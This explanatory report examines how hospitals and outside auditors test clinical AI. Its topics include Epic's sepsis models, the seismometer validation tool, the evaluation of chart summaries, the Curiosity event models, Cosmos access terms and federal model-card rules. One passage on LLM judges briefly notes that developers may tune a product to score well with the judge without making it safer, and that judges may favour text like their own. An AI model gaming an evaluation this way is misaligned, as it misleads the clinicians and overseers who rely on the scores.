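The national survey has limits too. In 2024, 51.5% of hospitals responded, and those that didn't were generally smaller, more rural and less likely to belong to a health system. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't help if hospitals that test their models are more willing to answer questions about testing. One person usually answers for the whole hospital, and nobody checks the answers. "Evaluated" could mean a year-long study or a few hours' work in a spreadsheet. The true share of hospitals doing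 all the steps above is therefore probably well below 46.7%. The survey also can't show whether hospitals test vendor models less than others, because its questions covered each hospital's models as a group.

### Epic's validation software

Epic released seismometer, free, open-source software for local testing, in May 2024. It is part of Epic's AI Trust and Assurance Suite, which automates data collection and mapping: finding the right fields in a hospital's records and putting them into a standard form. Seth Hain of Epic called mapping the most time-consuming part of validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*.

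Epic's *Getting Started* describes the two tables the software works from. One lists every prediction, with the patient, the time, the score and the model's inputs. The other lists events, such as diagnoses and treatments, with their times. In Epic's example of an events table, one patient meets two definitions of sepsis, so a hospital can test a model against both.

The software then matches predictions to events and reports the AUROC, the sensitivity and positive predictive value at each threshold, the share of patients flagged, the calibration and the warning time before the event. It can break results down by age, sex, race or department. Its fairness audit compares each group's results with those of the largest group and marks any ratio outside set limits, according to Epic's *User Guide*. With a 25% limit and a sensitivity of 60% in the largest group, the audit would mark any group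 whose sensitivity was below 48% or above 75%.

Hospitals still need someone who can read these charts. The guide describes a calibration chart that plots observed rates against predicted ones. Points above the diagonal on such a chart mean that more patients had the condition than the model predicted, so it underestimated their risk, but the guide interprets them as a sign that the model is overconfident. A hospital without a statistician could follow the guide and adjust its model in the wrong direction.

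The software covers predictive models from Epic and other developers. Its first template handles models that give a single output, such as a risk score. The software did not cover generative AI when it was released, though Epic said it planned to extend the software.

Some stakeholders saw a conflict of interest in a dominant vendor supplying the test for its own models. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, replied that the testing software was "completely agnostic to any of our code." Anyone can read the testing software's code, so a formula biased toward Epic's models would be easy to find. Hospitals can also change the code or add their own measures.

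But Epic still controls important parts of the process. Its instructions for extracting data from its records are in a separate document, and Epic's *Integration Guide* warns that some vendors' documents may be available only to their licensees. Epic also expects a model's developer to provide the report's background information and much of the configuration, including which outcomes to use, so Epic would provide these for its own models.

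These defaults could matter more than the formulas. For example, if a hospital's settings followed Epic's advice to disregard early sepsis scores, its report could look complete while leaving out many sepsis patients (30% at Michigan). The standard report also measures how long before the outcome the model gave its warning. To find out whether the model flagged patients before doctors acted, the hospital would have to add the first antibiotic or culture order as an event.

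A hospital that would otherwise test nothing is better off using Epic's testing software, despite the conflict of interest. The software could reveal that a model performs as badly as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan. But the hospital's clinicians should choose the outcome used in the test themselves, and an analyst should compare a sample of the extracted data with patients' charts.

The hospitals that most need the software may not be able to use it. They have to install a Python package and prepare the data, and Epic says the tool is mainly for data scientists and clinicians. Axios reported in *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* that Duke Health and UW Health, both academic systems, planned to study the tool for the Health AI Partnership, which develops good practice for AI in hospitals. The partnership said it would share the results with Epic to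 make the tool easier for community and rural hospitals to use. Michigan Medicine has used the tool to validate its sepsis model, according to Gamble's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models* (2025), but Michigan had been testing Epic's sepsis models for years without it.

### Testing AI that writes text

A chart summary often has no single right answer to score against, because two good doctors would summarize the same chart differently and both could be right. A surgeon may want last year's reaction to an anesthetic at the top, while a kidney specialist looks for the trend in laboratory results.

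Automated scores that compare an AI summary with one written by a person can therefore mislead. An accurate summary might score poorly because it uses different words, while one that matches nearly every word might score well despite getting a drug dose wrong. Current automated measures fail to assess clinical relevance and factual accuracy, according to CU Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*.

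One alternative is to check individual facts. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, includes DocLens among its measures for AI discharge summaries. A person or a language model extracts the important facts from an expert's summary and from the AI's, then checks how many of the expert's facts the AI included. This can catch a missing allergy, but the standard is still one expert's choice of facts.

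Hospitals can also have clinicians rate a model's summaries on a fixed scale. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents one, the PDSQI-9, which was tested on summaries of real records from several specialties. A University of Colorado researcher led the work with teams from other institutions, including Epic. Epic later published *evaluation-instruments*, a package that helps hospitals apply the scale. Epic therefore helped create a standard for judging its own summaries, although the academic partners and the published validation make the conflict of interest less serious than if Epic had worked alone.

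Rating summaries takes a lot of time. If reviewers read 100 summaries and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing 100 summaries without one. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 summaries with no serious error. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of clinicians' time, and a new version of the feature could make the result out of date.

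Researchers have tried using a second language model as the judge. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, models applied the PDSQI-9 to summaries of real patient records, and their ratings agreed strongly with those of human reviewers. A model judge would let a hospital check far more summaries than its staff could read. In a lecture at the University of Wisconsin, Liao and Chen (2026) warned that data shift, metric gaming and judge bias are common pitfalls. A judge that works well on one hospital's notes may do worse on another's. A developer may tune its product to score well with the judge without making it safer, and a language model may favor text that resembles its own. Hospitals can reduce these risks by having clinicians regularly rate a random sample of the summaries the judge has rated.

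Duke researchers have tested the language models Epic uses to draft replies to patients' messages. Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* describes how they compared clinicians' feedback with automated measures of qualities such as clarity, completeness and safety. Duke Health reported that the drafts did well on tone and readability, but some were incomplete. Clinicians could miss the absence of a warning more easily in a friendly, well-written draft than in a clumsy one, because they have less reason to read it slowly.

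Epic's own figures mostly measure speed and satisfaction. Epic says its tools help clinicians finish discharge summaries 20% to 30% faster, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. In an Epic survey reported by Fierce Healthcare, 68% of users said that visit summaries that drew on other organizations' notes had shown them something they would not otherwise have found. That is a real benefit if it holds up, but users can't report omissions they never noticed, so the survey gives little evidence of how often the summaries leave out something important.

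### Curiosity, a model with many uses

Epic trained its Curiosity models on Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use its software. In August 2025, Cosmos held records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), which calls the models by their earlier name, Comet. Only health systems that contribute records can use the data and the tools built from them.

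Curiosity works much like a language model, but it predicts medical events instead of words. The software turns a patient's history into a sequence of codes, called tokens, for visits, diagnoses, test results, drug orders, procedures and the time between them. An order for low-dose aspirin takes three tokens, each narrowing down the drug. During training, the model learns to predict the next token in millions of these histories.

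To make a forecast, the model generates a plausible next event, adds it to the patient's history and repeats these steps until it has simulated a set period, such as the next 30 days. It runs many of these simulations, and the software counts the results. If 12 of 60 simulated futures include a return to the hospital, the patient's estimated risk of readmission is 20%. The same simulations can give estimates for other events, without a separate model for each.

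The simulations are random, so the estimated risk varies each time they are run. With 60 simulations, a patient whose risk would settle at 20% after thousands of runs could easily get 12% one day and 28% the next. The lowest possible estimate above zero is 1.7%. In the 2025 tests of new diagnoses, each disease occurred in fewer than 1.5% of patients, so the estimates for most of the diseases were very coarse. Waxler and colleagues suggested that more simulations might help with rare events, though each one requires more computing.

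Epic's researchers and their partners tested the 2025 models on 78 tasks, using patients whose records they had kept out of training. For comparison, they trained separate models for each task. The table shows the AUROC scores of the largest version, which has a billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Prediction | Result against the best task-specific model |
|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Better (0.770 against 0.717) |
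| Flare-ups of chronic disease | Better on 4 of 5 tasks |
| Complications in patients treated for high blood pressure | Matched or better on 6 of 10 |
| New diagnoses within two years | Better on 1 of 6 |
| Complications in patients treated for high cholesterol | Worse on every diagnosis task |

*Source: Waxler and colleagues.*

The model did better on all six new diagnoses on a measure that puts more weight on whether flags are right, which is useful for rare diseases. These are strong results for a single model with no training for any particular task. But a hospital that cares about only one of these outcomes might do better with a model built for it.

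Epic described a larger version in November 2026. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 4.3 billion parameters and can take in twice as much patient history. Its data also include children, vital signs such as blood pressure, and recorded deaths. Its AUROC was 0.799 for adult readmissions, compared with 0.772 for the earlier version, and 0.942 for deaths within 30 days of hospital admission. Errors in predicting four laboratory results fell by 18% to 46%.

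The new version did worse for some groups of patients. For readmissions, its AUROC was only 0.718 in newborns. For sickle cell crises, it was 0.915 in adults but 0.820 to 0.847 in children, depending on age. These breakdowns are useful, and the 2025 paper had none. The researchers say they still need to check other important patient groups.

Eleven of the paper's 17 authors work for Epic. In both studies, the researchers divided patients at random, so the test patients came from the same health systems as the training patients. This makes the test easier than predicting for a hospital new to the model. The researchers also discarded unfinished simulations, which more often involved long periods or crowded medical records, so they may have removed some of the hardest cases. In the 2025 study, Curiosity often flagged a disease weeks before its diagnosis, but Waxler and colleagues could not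 tell whether doctors were already investigating it, a problem that also undermined Epic's first sepsis model.

Yale researchers tested Curiosity on 3,000 patients sent home from emergency departments after treatment for abdominal pain. In a preprint, they reported that it predicted hospital admissions after a return visit better than a conventional machine learning model, according to Fierce Healthcare. Yale scientists also helped write both of Epic's papers, so the university is a partner in the project as well as a tester. The result is encouraging for that use, but it is little evidence of how well Curiosity predicts strokes.

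Nagarathnam and colleagues write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible," and call for tests on future patients and calibration at each site. Curiosity is scheduled for release in March 2027, only four months after the paper. The organizations now validating it may fill some of those gaps, but a hospital that turns it on should still test each prediction it plans to use, with its own outcome and threshold.

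Old records are a poor test of the model at a hospital that contributes data to Cosmos. Epic used 90% of eligible Cosmos patients for training, so the hospital would mostly be testing the model on patients whose outcomes were in its training data. Training data for the August 2026 version end on April 16, 2025, so the hospital should use later outcomes or, better, run the model on current patients without showing clinicians its predictions.

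### When the vendor updates the model

A local test applies only to the version the hospital tested. Curiosity's two versions were available in February and August 2026, according to their names. On the six new diagnoses, the newer model's AUROC was slightly higher for five and 1.7% lower for asthma. That drop could be due to chance, but it shows how an upgrade could improve average performance and still do worse on the one task a hospital uses.

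Small technical changes can also have surprising effects. While building the newer version, Epic's engineers tried a method for handling longer histories that had worked in smaller models. It made the larger model leave out the ends of hospital visits and harmed its predictions of length of stay, so they dropped it. For this reason, Epic developer McGunigal advises model builders to "test and re-test" in the slides *Developing and Deploying AI in Healthcare*. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, told TechTarget that the company expects to put more effort into auditing, tracking and evaluating AI than into building it. Vendors will probably catch many faults before an update reaches hospitals, but they can't check every hospital's data and working practices.

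Ordinary monitoring may be too slow to catch the rest. If an update cut a sepsis model's sensitivity from 60% to 45%, a hospital would need about 85 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. A hospital with 100 cases a month would reach that number in less than four weeks, but one with 10 a month would need more than eight months, and by then the vendor may have updated the model again.

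Hospitals can spot some changes, such as a doubling in the share of patients flagged after an update, within days and without waiting for patient outcomes. But an update could also make a model worse at choosing which patients to flag without changing how many it flags. To catch that, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients before it switches. For models that summarize charts, it can keep a set of charts known to be hard to summarize correctly, such as one that mentions an allergy only in an old note, and test every new version on them.

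These checks are much easier if the vendor announces the update, identifies the version and keeps the old one running for a while. Otherwise, when alerts suddenly change, the hospital has to work out whether the cause was the model, a change in the hospital's patients or a new laboratory machine.

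## Can outside auditors examine vendor models?

An outside auditor can examine a vendor model only with help from whoever holds the model, its scores or the patients' records. A hospital can supply enough data to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients, but the vendor usually controls access to the model itself. For certified software, federal rules stop vendors from silencing most people who publish a model's error rates, but they don't give anyone the data needed to calculate those rates.

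Nearly all the published tests of Epic's sepsis models came from researchers at Epic's customers. Most were independent of Epic, but not of the hospitals using the model. Researchers with no tie to Epic or those hospitals have a much harder time testing the models.

### Five kinds of access

A university researcher with no connection to a vendor or its customers may need five things to audit a sepsis model, and different parties control them.

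| What the auditor needs | Who can grant it | What the audit can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of the model's purpose, inputs, training data and past tests | The vendor, or a hospital if its contract allows | Whether the hospital uses the model as intended, and whether results match the vendor's claims |
| The model's scores, with times | The hospital | How often the model flags patients, and when |
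| Patients' outcomes, linked to the scores | The hospital, usually with an ethics board's approval | Whether the flags were right, and whether they came before doctors acted |
| The model itself: its inputs and weights, and ideally a copy that runs | The vendor, though a hospital may be able to view parts of it | Why the model fails, and how it would behave if its inputs changed |
| Freedom to publish | The vendor and the hospital, within legal limits | The audit can still reach a result, but other hospitals won't learn of it |

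Even customers can have trouble finding clear documentation. When Wong and colleagues compared their results for version 2 with Epic's own figures, they took those figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. Other researchers can't look up that meeting or see how Epic ran its tests. Hospitals may also get less documentation in future because HTI-5, a federal rule finalized in October 2026, drops the requirement for AI model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

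An auditor needs patient outcomes as well as scores to judge whether a model's alerts are correct. At Michigan, researchers could use version 1's scores to count the patients it flagged, but they needed outcomes to find that most of those flags were false alarms. Auditors also need outcomes to judge fairness, because a model that flags older patients more often might be biased, or older patients might get sepsis more often. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was more common in older, male and White patients. Version 2's performance followed those differences, with no major departures by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

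A hospital can run a test designed by someone else without handing over patient records. In the four-system study, a review board at each site approved the work and waived the requirement for patient consent because the risk was minimal. The researchers analyzed each site's data separately and pooled only the results. An outside auditor could do the same by writing the analysis and asking hospitals to run it. But the auditor would depend on hospital staff to extract the data correctly, and couldn't open a patient's chart to check a surprising result.

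Scores and outcomes can show that a model fails without showing why. Kamran and colleagues, for example, could only estimate indirectly how much version 1 relied on doctors' orders. An auditor with a working copy of the model could measure this directly by deleting antibiotic orders and recalculating the same patients' scores.

Version 2 is also harder to inspect than version 1, because hospitals can retrain it. An auditor who inspects one hospital's copy learns only part of what another hospital is running. Wong and colleagues could not evaluate the model as Epic ships it, because all four health systems had already retrained their copies.

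### What customers' own studies leave out

The four-system study had 16 authors, all of whom worked at universities or health systems. Three had led earlier studies of version 1. Andrew Wong led the first Michigan study, Patrick Lyons the nine-hospital study, and Yasir Tarabichi the MetroHealth trial. Their experience is a strength, but the overlap also suggests that few people do this work.

Their study of version 2 covered nine hospitals. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham studies covered another 12. Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025, so even if that count included all 21 studied hospitals, researchers had published results for about 3% of the total.

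It is hard to say whether the model does better or worse at other hospitals. Version 2 did best at the two systems that included community and safety-net hospitals, so a small hospital might get better results than Michigan did. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how consistently they can get the blood count the model needs in a patient's first hour. A hospital without research staff is also less likely to retrain the model well or to notice that it has failed.

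Hospitals can also choose what to publish, and one that finds its alerts missed many patients may fear lawsuits from their families. A hospital that already depends on a model can't easily hide its alerts during a test. Wong and colleagues thought it would have been ideal to run both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care.

The largest gap is in comparisons between vendors. A hospital usually runs one vendor's EHR and so has only that vendor's scores. Wong and colleagues compared version 2 with published results for other models. They found that its AUROC was generally lower than those reported for COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, but those results came from different patients. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, so a difference of 0.05 between two models in separate studies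 could be due entirely to differences between the hospitals. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients, which would require two vendors to cooperate or a hospital to install a competing model alongside its vendor's.

### What contracts can restrict

A hospital can't give an auditor rights that it lacks under its own contract with the vendor. A confidentiality clause may let staff read the vendor's test results but not share them. An intellectual property clause may forbid copying the software or reconstructing its formula, which could rule out some ways to find out why a model fails.

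MGMA, an association of medical practices, said that before a 2020 federal rule, many practices would have breached their contracts by raising concerns about their EHR software with the government.

Contracts also determine who pays for a model's errors. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns of vendors that shift risk to healthcare organizations through one-sided terms. A vendor that bears little of the cost has less reason to pay for outside testing. The hospital has more reason to test, but it may be reluctant to publish a bad result that a patient's lawyer could use.

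ECU Health's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025) limits Epic's total liability to $100,000 for each organization that gets Cosmos, Epic's pool of patient records, through that health system. The sample agreement for individual users limits direct damages to $100. An organization must also cover Epic's costs if it, its users or its patients sue over the way Epic and the Cosmos governing council oversee the data, including for negligence, as far as the law allows. The limits may be low because Epic charges no license fee for Cosmos, and the terms for its main record software may differ.

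### Does federal law protect publishing error rates?

One condition of federal certification for a vendor's software restricts gag clauses. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, the vendor may not restrict communication about the software's usability, interoperability, or security; users' experiences with it; how a user has used it; or the vendor's business practices in exchanging health data.

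The list does not mention accuracy, so the answer depends on how broadly one reads the six subjects. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) defines them broadly. It treats alerts and clinical decision support as part of usability, and it includes under user experiences anything that could affect the software's effectiveness or performance. The last subject includes ways in which the software "did not function as was represented by the developer." A hospital's finding that most of its sepsis alerts were false fits all three descriptions. The condition therefore very probably protects publishing the error rates of a model that staff have used, although this is an interpretation of the text, not a court's decision.

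The most important limit on this protection is that a vendor may restrict communication about "non-user-facing" aspects of its software, which ONC says can include documentation, design specifications and algorithms that run in the background. A researcher could publish a model's sensitivity, but the vendor could forbid them from publishing the model's weights or quoting a confidential document.

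Silent tests are less clear. The analysts who run them seem to have the stronger argument, because ONC's definition of user experience also covers configuring and implementing software, which is what they are doing. A vendor might still argue that the scores are not user-facing because clinicians never see them.

A vendor may also restrict people from sharing what they learned solely by helping it test a product before release. If the condition covers Curiosity, Epic could ask the organizations now validating it to keep their results private until its release, planned for March 2027. After the release, Epic could no longer use this exception to stop them from discussing the six subjects.

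ONC protects everyone except a vendor's employees and contractors, and *The Communications Condition of Certification* (ONC, 2022) specifically mentions researchers. But an auditor the vendor hires may count as a contractor, and the vendor could then prevent publication of an unfavorable result.

Reports of hazards in the software get stronger protection when they go to government agencies, hospital accreditors or patient safety organizations. Anyone may make such a report, even if it reveals confidential information or intellectual property. A researcher could use a model's weights to explain a danger to a regulator, but might not be free to publish them in a journal.

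The condition applies only to certified software. If a vendor sells an AI model as a separate product without certification, what a hospital can say about it may depend on the contract. The condition also binds vendors, not their customers, so a hospital that buys the software can still forbid its staff to publish. It protects speech but gives no one a right of access, so a vendor can refuse to show an auditor its model, and a hospital can refuse to share its scores.

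Since June 30, 2020, vendors have not been allowed to put certain gag clauses in new contracts. They must remove old ones when they next renew or change a contract. Until then, they must tell customers every year that they won't enforce them. ONC held off enforcing these duties until April 2021. Its guide also bars retaliation and intimidation. A vendor that enforces a prohibited clause risks losing its certification.

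That penalty would be hard to use against a vendor as large as Epic. Hospitals need certified software to take full part in some Medicare programs, so decertifying Epic's software would punish its customers too. Vendors can still sue for intellectual property infringement or respond to statements they consider false. A small hospital might decide that publishing isn't worth the risk, even if it would probably win a lawsuit.

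This year's deregulation appears to have left the condition in place. HTI-5, published as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), addresses five other conditions of certification but not this one.

### Terms a hospital can demand

The law gives auditors no right of access, so a hospital's contract matters a great deal. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers model clauses on data ownership, use of data for AI training, product updates, performance standards and liability. Its cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, including hospitals, insurers and technology companies, and its guide explicitly covers AI built into EHRs.

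Several of the guide's recommendations would help an auditor as well as the hospital. The guide advises hospitals to require documentation of the vendor's own tests and advance notice of changes. It also recommends trying AI in a staging environment, a copy of the system that staff don't use for patient care, and retesting it after updates. Procedures for restoring an earlier version of a model would let a hospital undo a bad update and let an auditor compare the two versions.

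How much scrutiny a model gets depends partly on how the hospital classifies it. The guide rates decision support as medium impact if clinicians make the final decision, but it rates predictive models that influence treatment planning as high impact. A sepsis alert could fit either description, so a short-staffed hospital might reasonably choose the lower rating and do less testing.

A hospital that wants outside audits should also make sure it can export every score with its timestamp and the model's version number. Without the version number, an auditor might combine results from different versions of the model. The contract should let the hospital share those scores with researchers under a privacy agreement and publish the results. These rights should include models outside the vendor's certified software.

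Large health systems have the best chance of winning such terms. Smaller organizations often get Epic's software through a larger system and have to accept a contract they did not negotiate. The guide includes a minimum set of questions for small and rural hospitals, but following it is voluntary, and a vendor can decline to answer. Hospitals would have more leverage if many asked for the same clauses.

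### The terms of Curiosity's virtual laboratory

Epic has given some researchers a way to examine its Curiosity models before hospitals use them in care. According to Epic, researchers from organizations that contribute to Cosmos have been able to test new uses for the models in a virtual laboratory since February 2026. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* also describes tools the company provides for viewing a patient's projected future. This early access is a clear improvement on what happened with the first sepsis model, which hospitals used for years before any independent researcher published a test of it. Researchers have about a year to find problems before Curiosity's planned release.

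Access to the laboratory is restricted. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people affiliated with a participating organization that approves them can use Cosmos directly, and nobody can buy access. A university researcher at an Epic customer could qualify. Under the rules attached to ECU Health's agreement, an auditor from a consultancy or another vendor would need the governing council's recommendation, the agreement of most Cosmos members and Epic's consent. These rules predate the laboratory's opening, but they probably apply there too because Epic built Curiosity within Cosmos.

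Funding also affects who can do an audit. Participating organizations may use Cosmos for research they pay for themselves and may publish the findings freely. Research with any other funding requires Epic's approval and sometimes the council's. The process is faster for projects funded entirely by governments or nonprofits. A researcher with a federal grant to look for faults in Epic's model would therefore need Epic's permission to use Cosmos.

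Every Cosmos user must disclose funding sources, and Epic audits all activity, according to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*. The Cosmos community elects the 15-member council that oversees the rules, but a rule change needs Epic's approval as well as a majority of the council, so customers can't widen access on their own.

Researchers can't take individual patients' data out of Cosmos. UC Davis Health tells its staff that even summary files and images can leave only after Epic reviews them by hand. These limits protect patients' privacy, but the review also lets Epic see an auditor's results before anyone else does. According to Epic's *Cosmos Publication Checklist* (2026), researchers are responsible for their conclusions and for making sure their science is sound.

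Cosmos's privacy protections limit what an audit can find. Cosmos conceals which organization each record came from, removes geographic information and shifts patients' dates, according to YSPH DSDE's *Epic Cosmos*, a Yale guide for researchers. The rules also forbid users from identifying hospitals or publishing market comparisons of them. A researcher could measure Curiosity's average accuracy across the country but would struggle to find the hospitals where it fails, even though the performance of Epic's sepsis models varied greatly between hospitals.

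Shifted dates could also be a problem, because a fair test should use outcomes from after the model's training data end. Researchers who can't see the true dates may need Epic to identify the patients with those outcomes. A participating hospital could avoid both problems by running Curiosity on its own current patients, because it already knows their identities and the true dates in their records.

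The costs of working with Cosmos data are modest for a university but could deter a small hospital. UC Davis Health puts the required training at about $800 and two days of classes. The University of Ottawa lists $1,056 for training, plus charges for building the dataset, a data scientist's time and Epic's support of the system.

### Independent laboratories and voluntary accreditation

A separate testing laboratory could fill some of the gaps that customers' studies leave. In December 2023, Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues proposed in the medical journal JAMA a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test health AI models by shared methods and publish reports on how well they worked. Officials from ONC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) co-wrote the article, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) took up the plan.

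Such a laboratory could run several vendors' sepsis models on the same patients, which a single hospital can rarely do. It would need patient records detailed enough to supply each model's inputs and a working copy of each model, so vendors would have to take part. A good result wouldn't guarantee good performance at a particular hospital, and each hospital would still have to choose its own alert threshold.

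Critics worry that large companies and health systems would control the tests. CHAI is a nonprofit whose members include major technology companies and academic medical centers, some of which make AI products. Republican members of Congress warned the FDA in 2024 that established companies could end up judging smaller competitors. A start-up might have to show its model to a rival, or pay for a test that a large vendor could afford more easily.

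CHAI's defenders reply that it would set standards and certify laboratories but not test models itself, and that its members include start-ups and patient groups. Its draft framework of October 2024 would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with model developers. Disclosure helps, but a laboratory that depends on vendors for its income still has a reason to please them. A stronger safeguard would be to stop vendors from choosing their own laboratory and to publish every result, including failures.

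The Health AI Partnership instead aims to help hospitals choose, test and monitor AI themselves. Duke and several other health systems and organizations set it up with support from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. It depends less on vendors' money and cooperation than a testing laboratory would. But it can help only hospitals that have staff to do the work, and each still has to get access from its vendor.

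Accreditors could put more pressure on hospitals to test AI models. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias checks, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, as is the certification program the two organizations planned to go with it.

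Certification of this kind would apply to the hospital, not the model. It could show that someone checks the sepsis alerts every month, but a hospital with an excellent monitoring process could still be using a poor model. The Joint Commission also gets most of its income from the organizations it accredits, so it has a reason to avoid demands that would drive them away. It could still help auditors, because the communications condition lets anyone report a software hazard to an accreditor, including confidential details. The Joint Commission could collect these reports from many hospitals and notice a fault that no single hospital had enough cases to detect.

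## What must vendors disclose to have their software certified?

Since January 1, 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive model in certified EHR software has had to give hospitals 31 facts about the model, including its purpose, training data and measured performance. ONC is ending this requirement on December 28, 2026. It sets no minimum accuracy, and a vendor whose model has had no outside test can say so and still get its software certified. But it entitles every hospital to the same basic information without having to negotiate for it.

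### Why a voluntary program binds vendors

Vendors have their products certified against criteria that ONC publishes, most of which describe a capability the software must have. Certification is voluntary, but few hospitals would buy an uncertified record system because they need certified software to participate fully in some Medicare programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to National Law Review.

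ONC can therefore change the software in almost every hospital by changing the criteria. It did so with HTI-1, the rule it finalized in December 2023. Vendors had until the end of 2024 to meet a new criterion for decision support. After that, software that didn't meet it would no longer count as a "Base EHR," the program's core set of functions, according to ONC's guide *Decision support interventions*. Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft, according to *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* in Becker's Hospital Review. ONC argued in the final rule that more openness would raise public trust in predictive models and encourage the use of fair, valid and safe ones.

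ONC asked for little proof that vendors complied. A vendor could meet the criterion by attestation, which meant declaring its compliance to an ONC-authorized certification body. The body then verified that the vendor had made the declaration. Certification did not require anyone to check a model's stated AUROC against test data.

### Which models the rule covered

HTI-1 imposed its main duties on vendors for "predictive decision support interventions." ONC defines these as technology that supports decisions, uses algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data," and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Both versions of Epic's sepsis model fit this definition because Epic used past patients' data to decide how much weight to give each measurement. Older formulas also fit, such as APACHE IV, which intensive care units use to score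 how ill patients are.

HTI-1 did not classify an alert that recommends a follow-up visit within 12 weeks, based on a national guideline, as predictive, because people wrote its logic. It called such alerts "evidence-based" and required vendors to disclose only 13 facts about them, most of which concern the patient characteristics the alerts use.

The definition took no account of risk, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), so a model that predicted how long patients would stay needed the same description as one that predicted sepsis. It was less clear whether the definition covered generative features. A chart summary, for example, could count as an analysis that supports a decision. ONC published examples of what would probably qualify but left vendors to judge whether their own products did.

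### The 31 source attributes

ONC called the required facts "source attributes," and many people call the full set a "model card." The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups. The table shows what some entries could look like for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, based on published studies of the model, not on Epic's own card.

| Group, with number of attributes | Example for version 2 | Could a vendor mark it unavailable? |
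|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Developed by Epic; produces a risk score, which is a prediction | No |
| Purpose (4) | Prompts nurses and doctors to check hospital patients for sepsis; informs their decisions and does not replace them | No |
| Cautions (2) | Disregard scores from the first hour until a blood count is available | No |
| Development and inputs (4) | Which patients Epic included in training, whether age, sex or race is an input, and how relevant the training data are to the hospitals using the model | No |
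| Fairness in development (2) | How Epic looked for bias and reduced it | No |
| External validation (4) | Tufts researchers tested the global version on 31,951 encounters at three hospitals | Yes |
| Performance (5) | AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's tests and 0.86 at Tufts, with references to any studies of patients' outcomes | Three of the five |
| Monitoring (4) | At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at the threshold that caught 60% of cases | Two of the four |
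| Updates (2) | How often Epic updates the model and corrects faults | Yes |

*Source for the groups and the last column: ONC.*

The Michigan result falls under monitoring because the regulation separates external data, which come from a source other than the one used to build the model, from local data, which come from the hospital that uses it. Michigan had retrained version 2 on its own patients, so its results describe local performance. Tufts had not retrained it, so its study is a clearer external test.

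ONC gave vendors a lot of freedom in filling in the card. It set no format, and its guide states that the program has no requirements for "specific measures of validity or fairness." A vendor could report an AUROC and leave out the positive predictive value, although a hospital needs both to judge an alert. The vendor could also choose the disease definition that gave the best result. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of version 2 varied with the definition of sepsis.

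### What vendors could leave unanswered

HTI-1 let vendors mark external validation as unavailable. For 11 of the 31 attributes, the software had to "indicate when information is not available." Four of these describe the external validation. Three cover the model's accuracy and fairness in external data and any studies of its effect on patients. Two cover its accuracy and fairness in local data, and the last two cover updates. Vendors had to disclose that this information was missing, but they didn't have to run tests to supply it.

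The regulation appears to require the other 20 attributes. In September 2024, however, ONC added guidance for models with incomplete records, especially those developed many years earlier. A vendor that had searched diligently for a fact without finding it could enter "Unknown," but had to correct the entry if the fact later became known. A vendor using a published formula like APACHE IV might never have had the training data, so it could state that a description of the training patients was unavailable.

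Some flexibility was reasonable, because without it vendors might have withdrawn useful old formulas when nobody could reconstruct the data behind them. It also helps a hospital when a vendor openly admits that a model has not been tested externally, since the hospital would otherwise have to find that out for itself. But "Unknown" could become the easiest answer, because a vendor that never tested its model elsewhere had less work to do and risked less embarrassment than one that tested it and reported a poor result.

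The value of the cards therefore depends heavily on what vendors wrote in them. The four-system study of version 2 got Epic's performance figures from a video meeting with company employees in February 2025, a month after the requirement took effect. This suggests that Epic's card was not the study's main source for figures the card was supposed to contain. It doesn't show that the card was incomplete, because the researchers may have wanted more detail than a card would give.

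### Vendor models and everyone else's

The EHR vendor had to complete cards only for models it supplied. For a hospital's own model, or a third-party model that the hospital bought separately, the vendor had to provide the fields but did not have to fill them in.

| Vendor's duty under HTI-1 | Models the vendor supplies | Models from the hospital or a separate third party |
|---|---|---|
| Let authorized users switch the model on | Yes | Yes |
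| Let authorized users read, enter and change source attributes | Yes | Yes |
| Fill in the attributes and keep them current | Yes | No |
| Mark information that is unavailable | Yes | No |
| Manage the model's risks and publish a summary | Yes | No |

*Source: ONC.*

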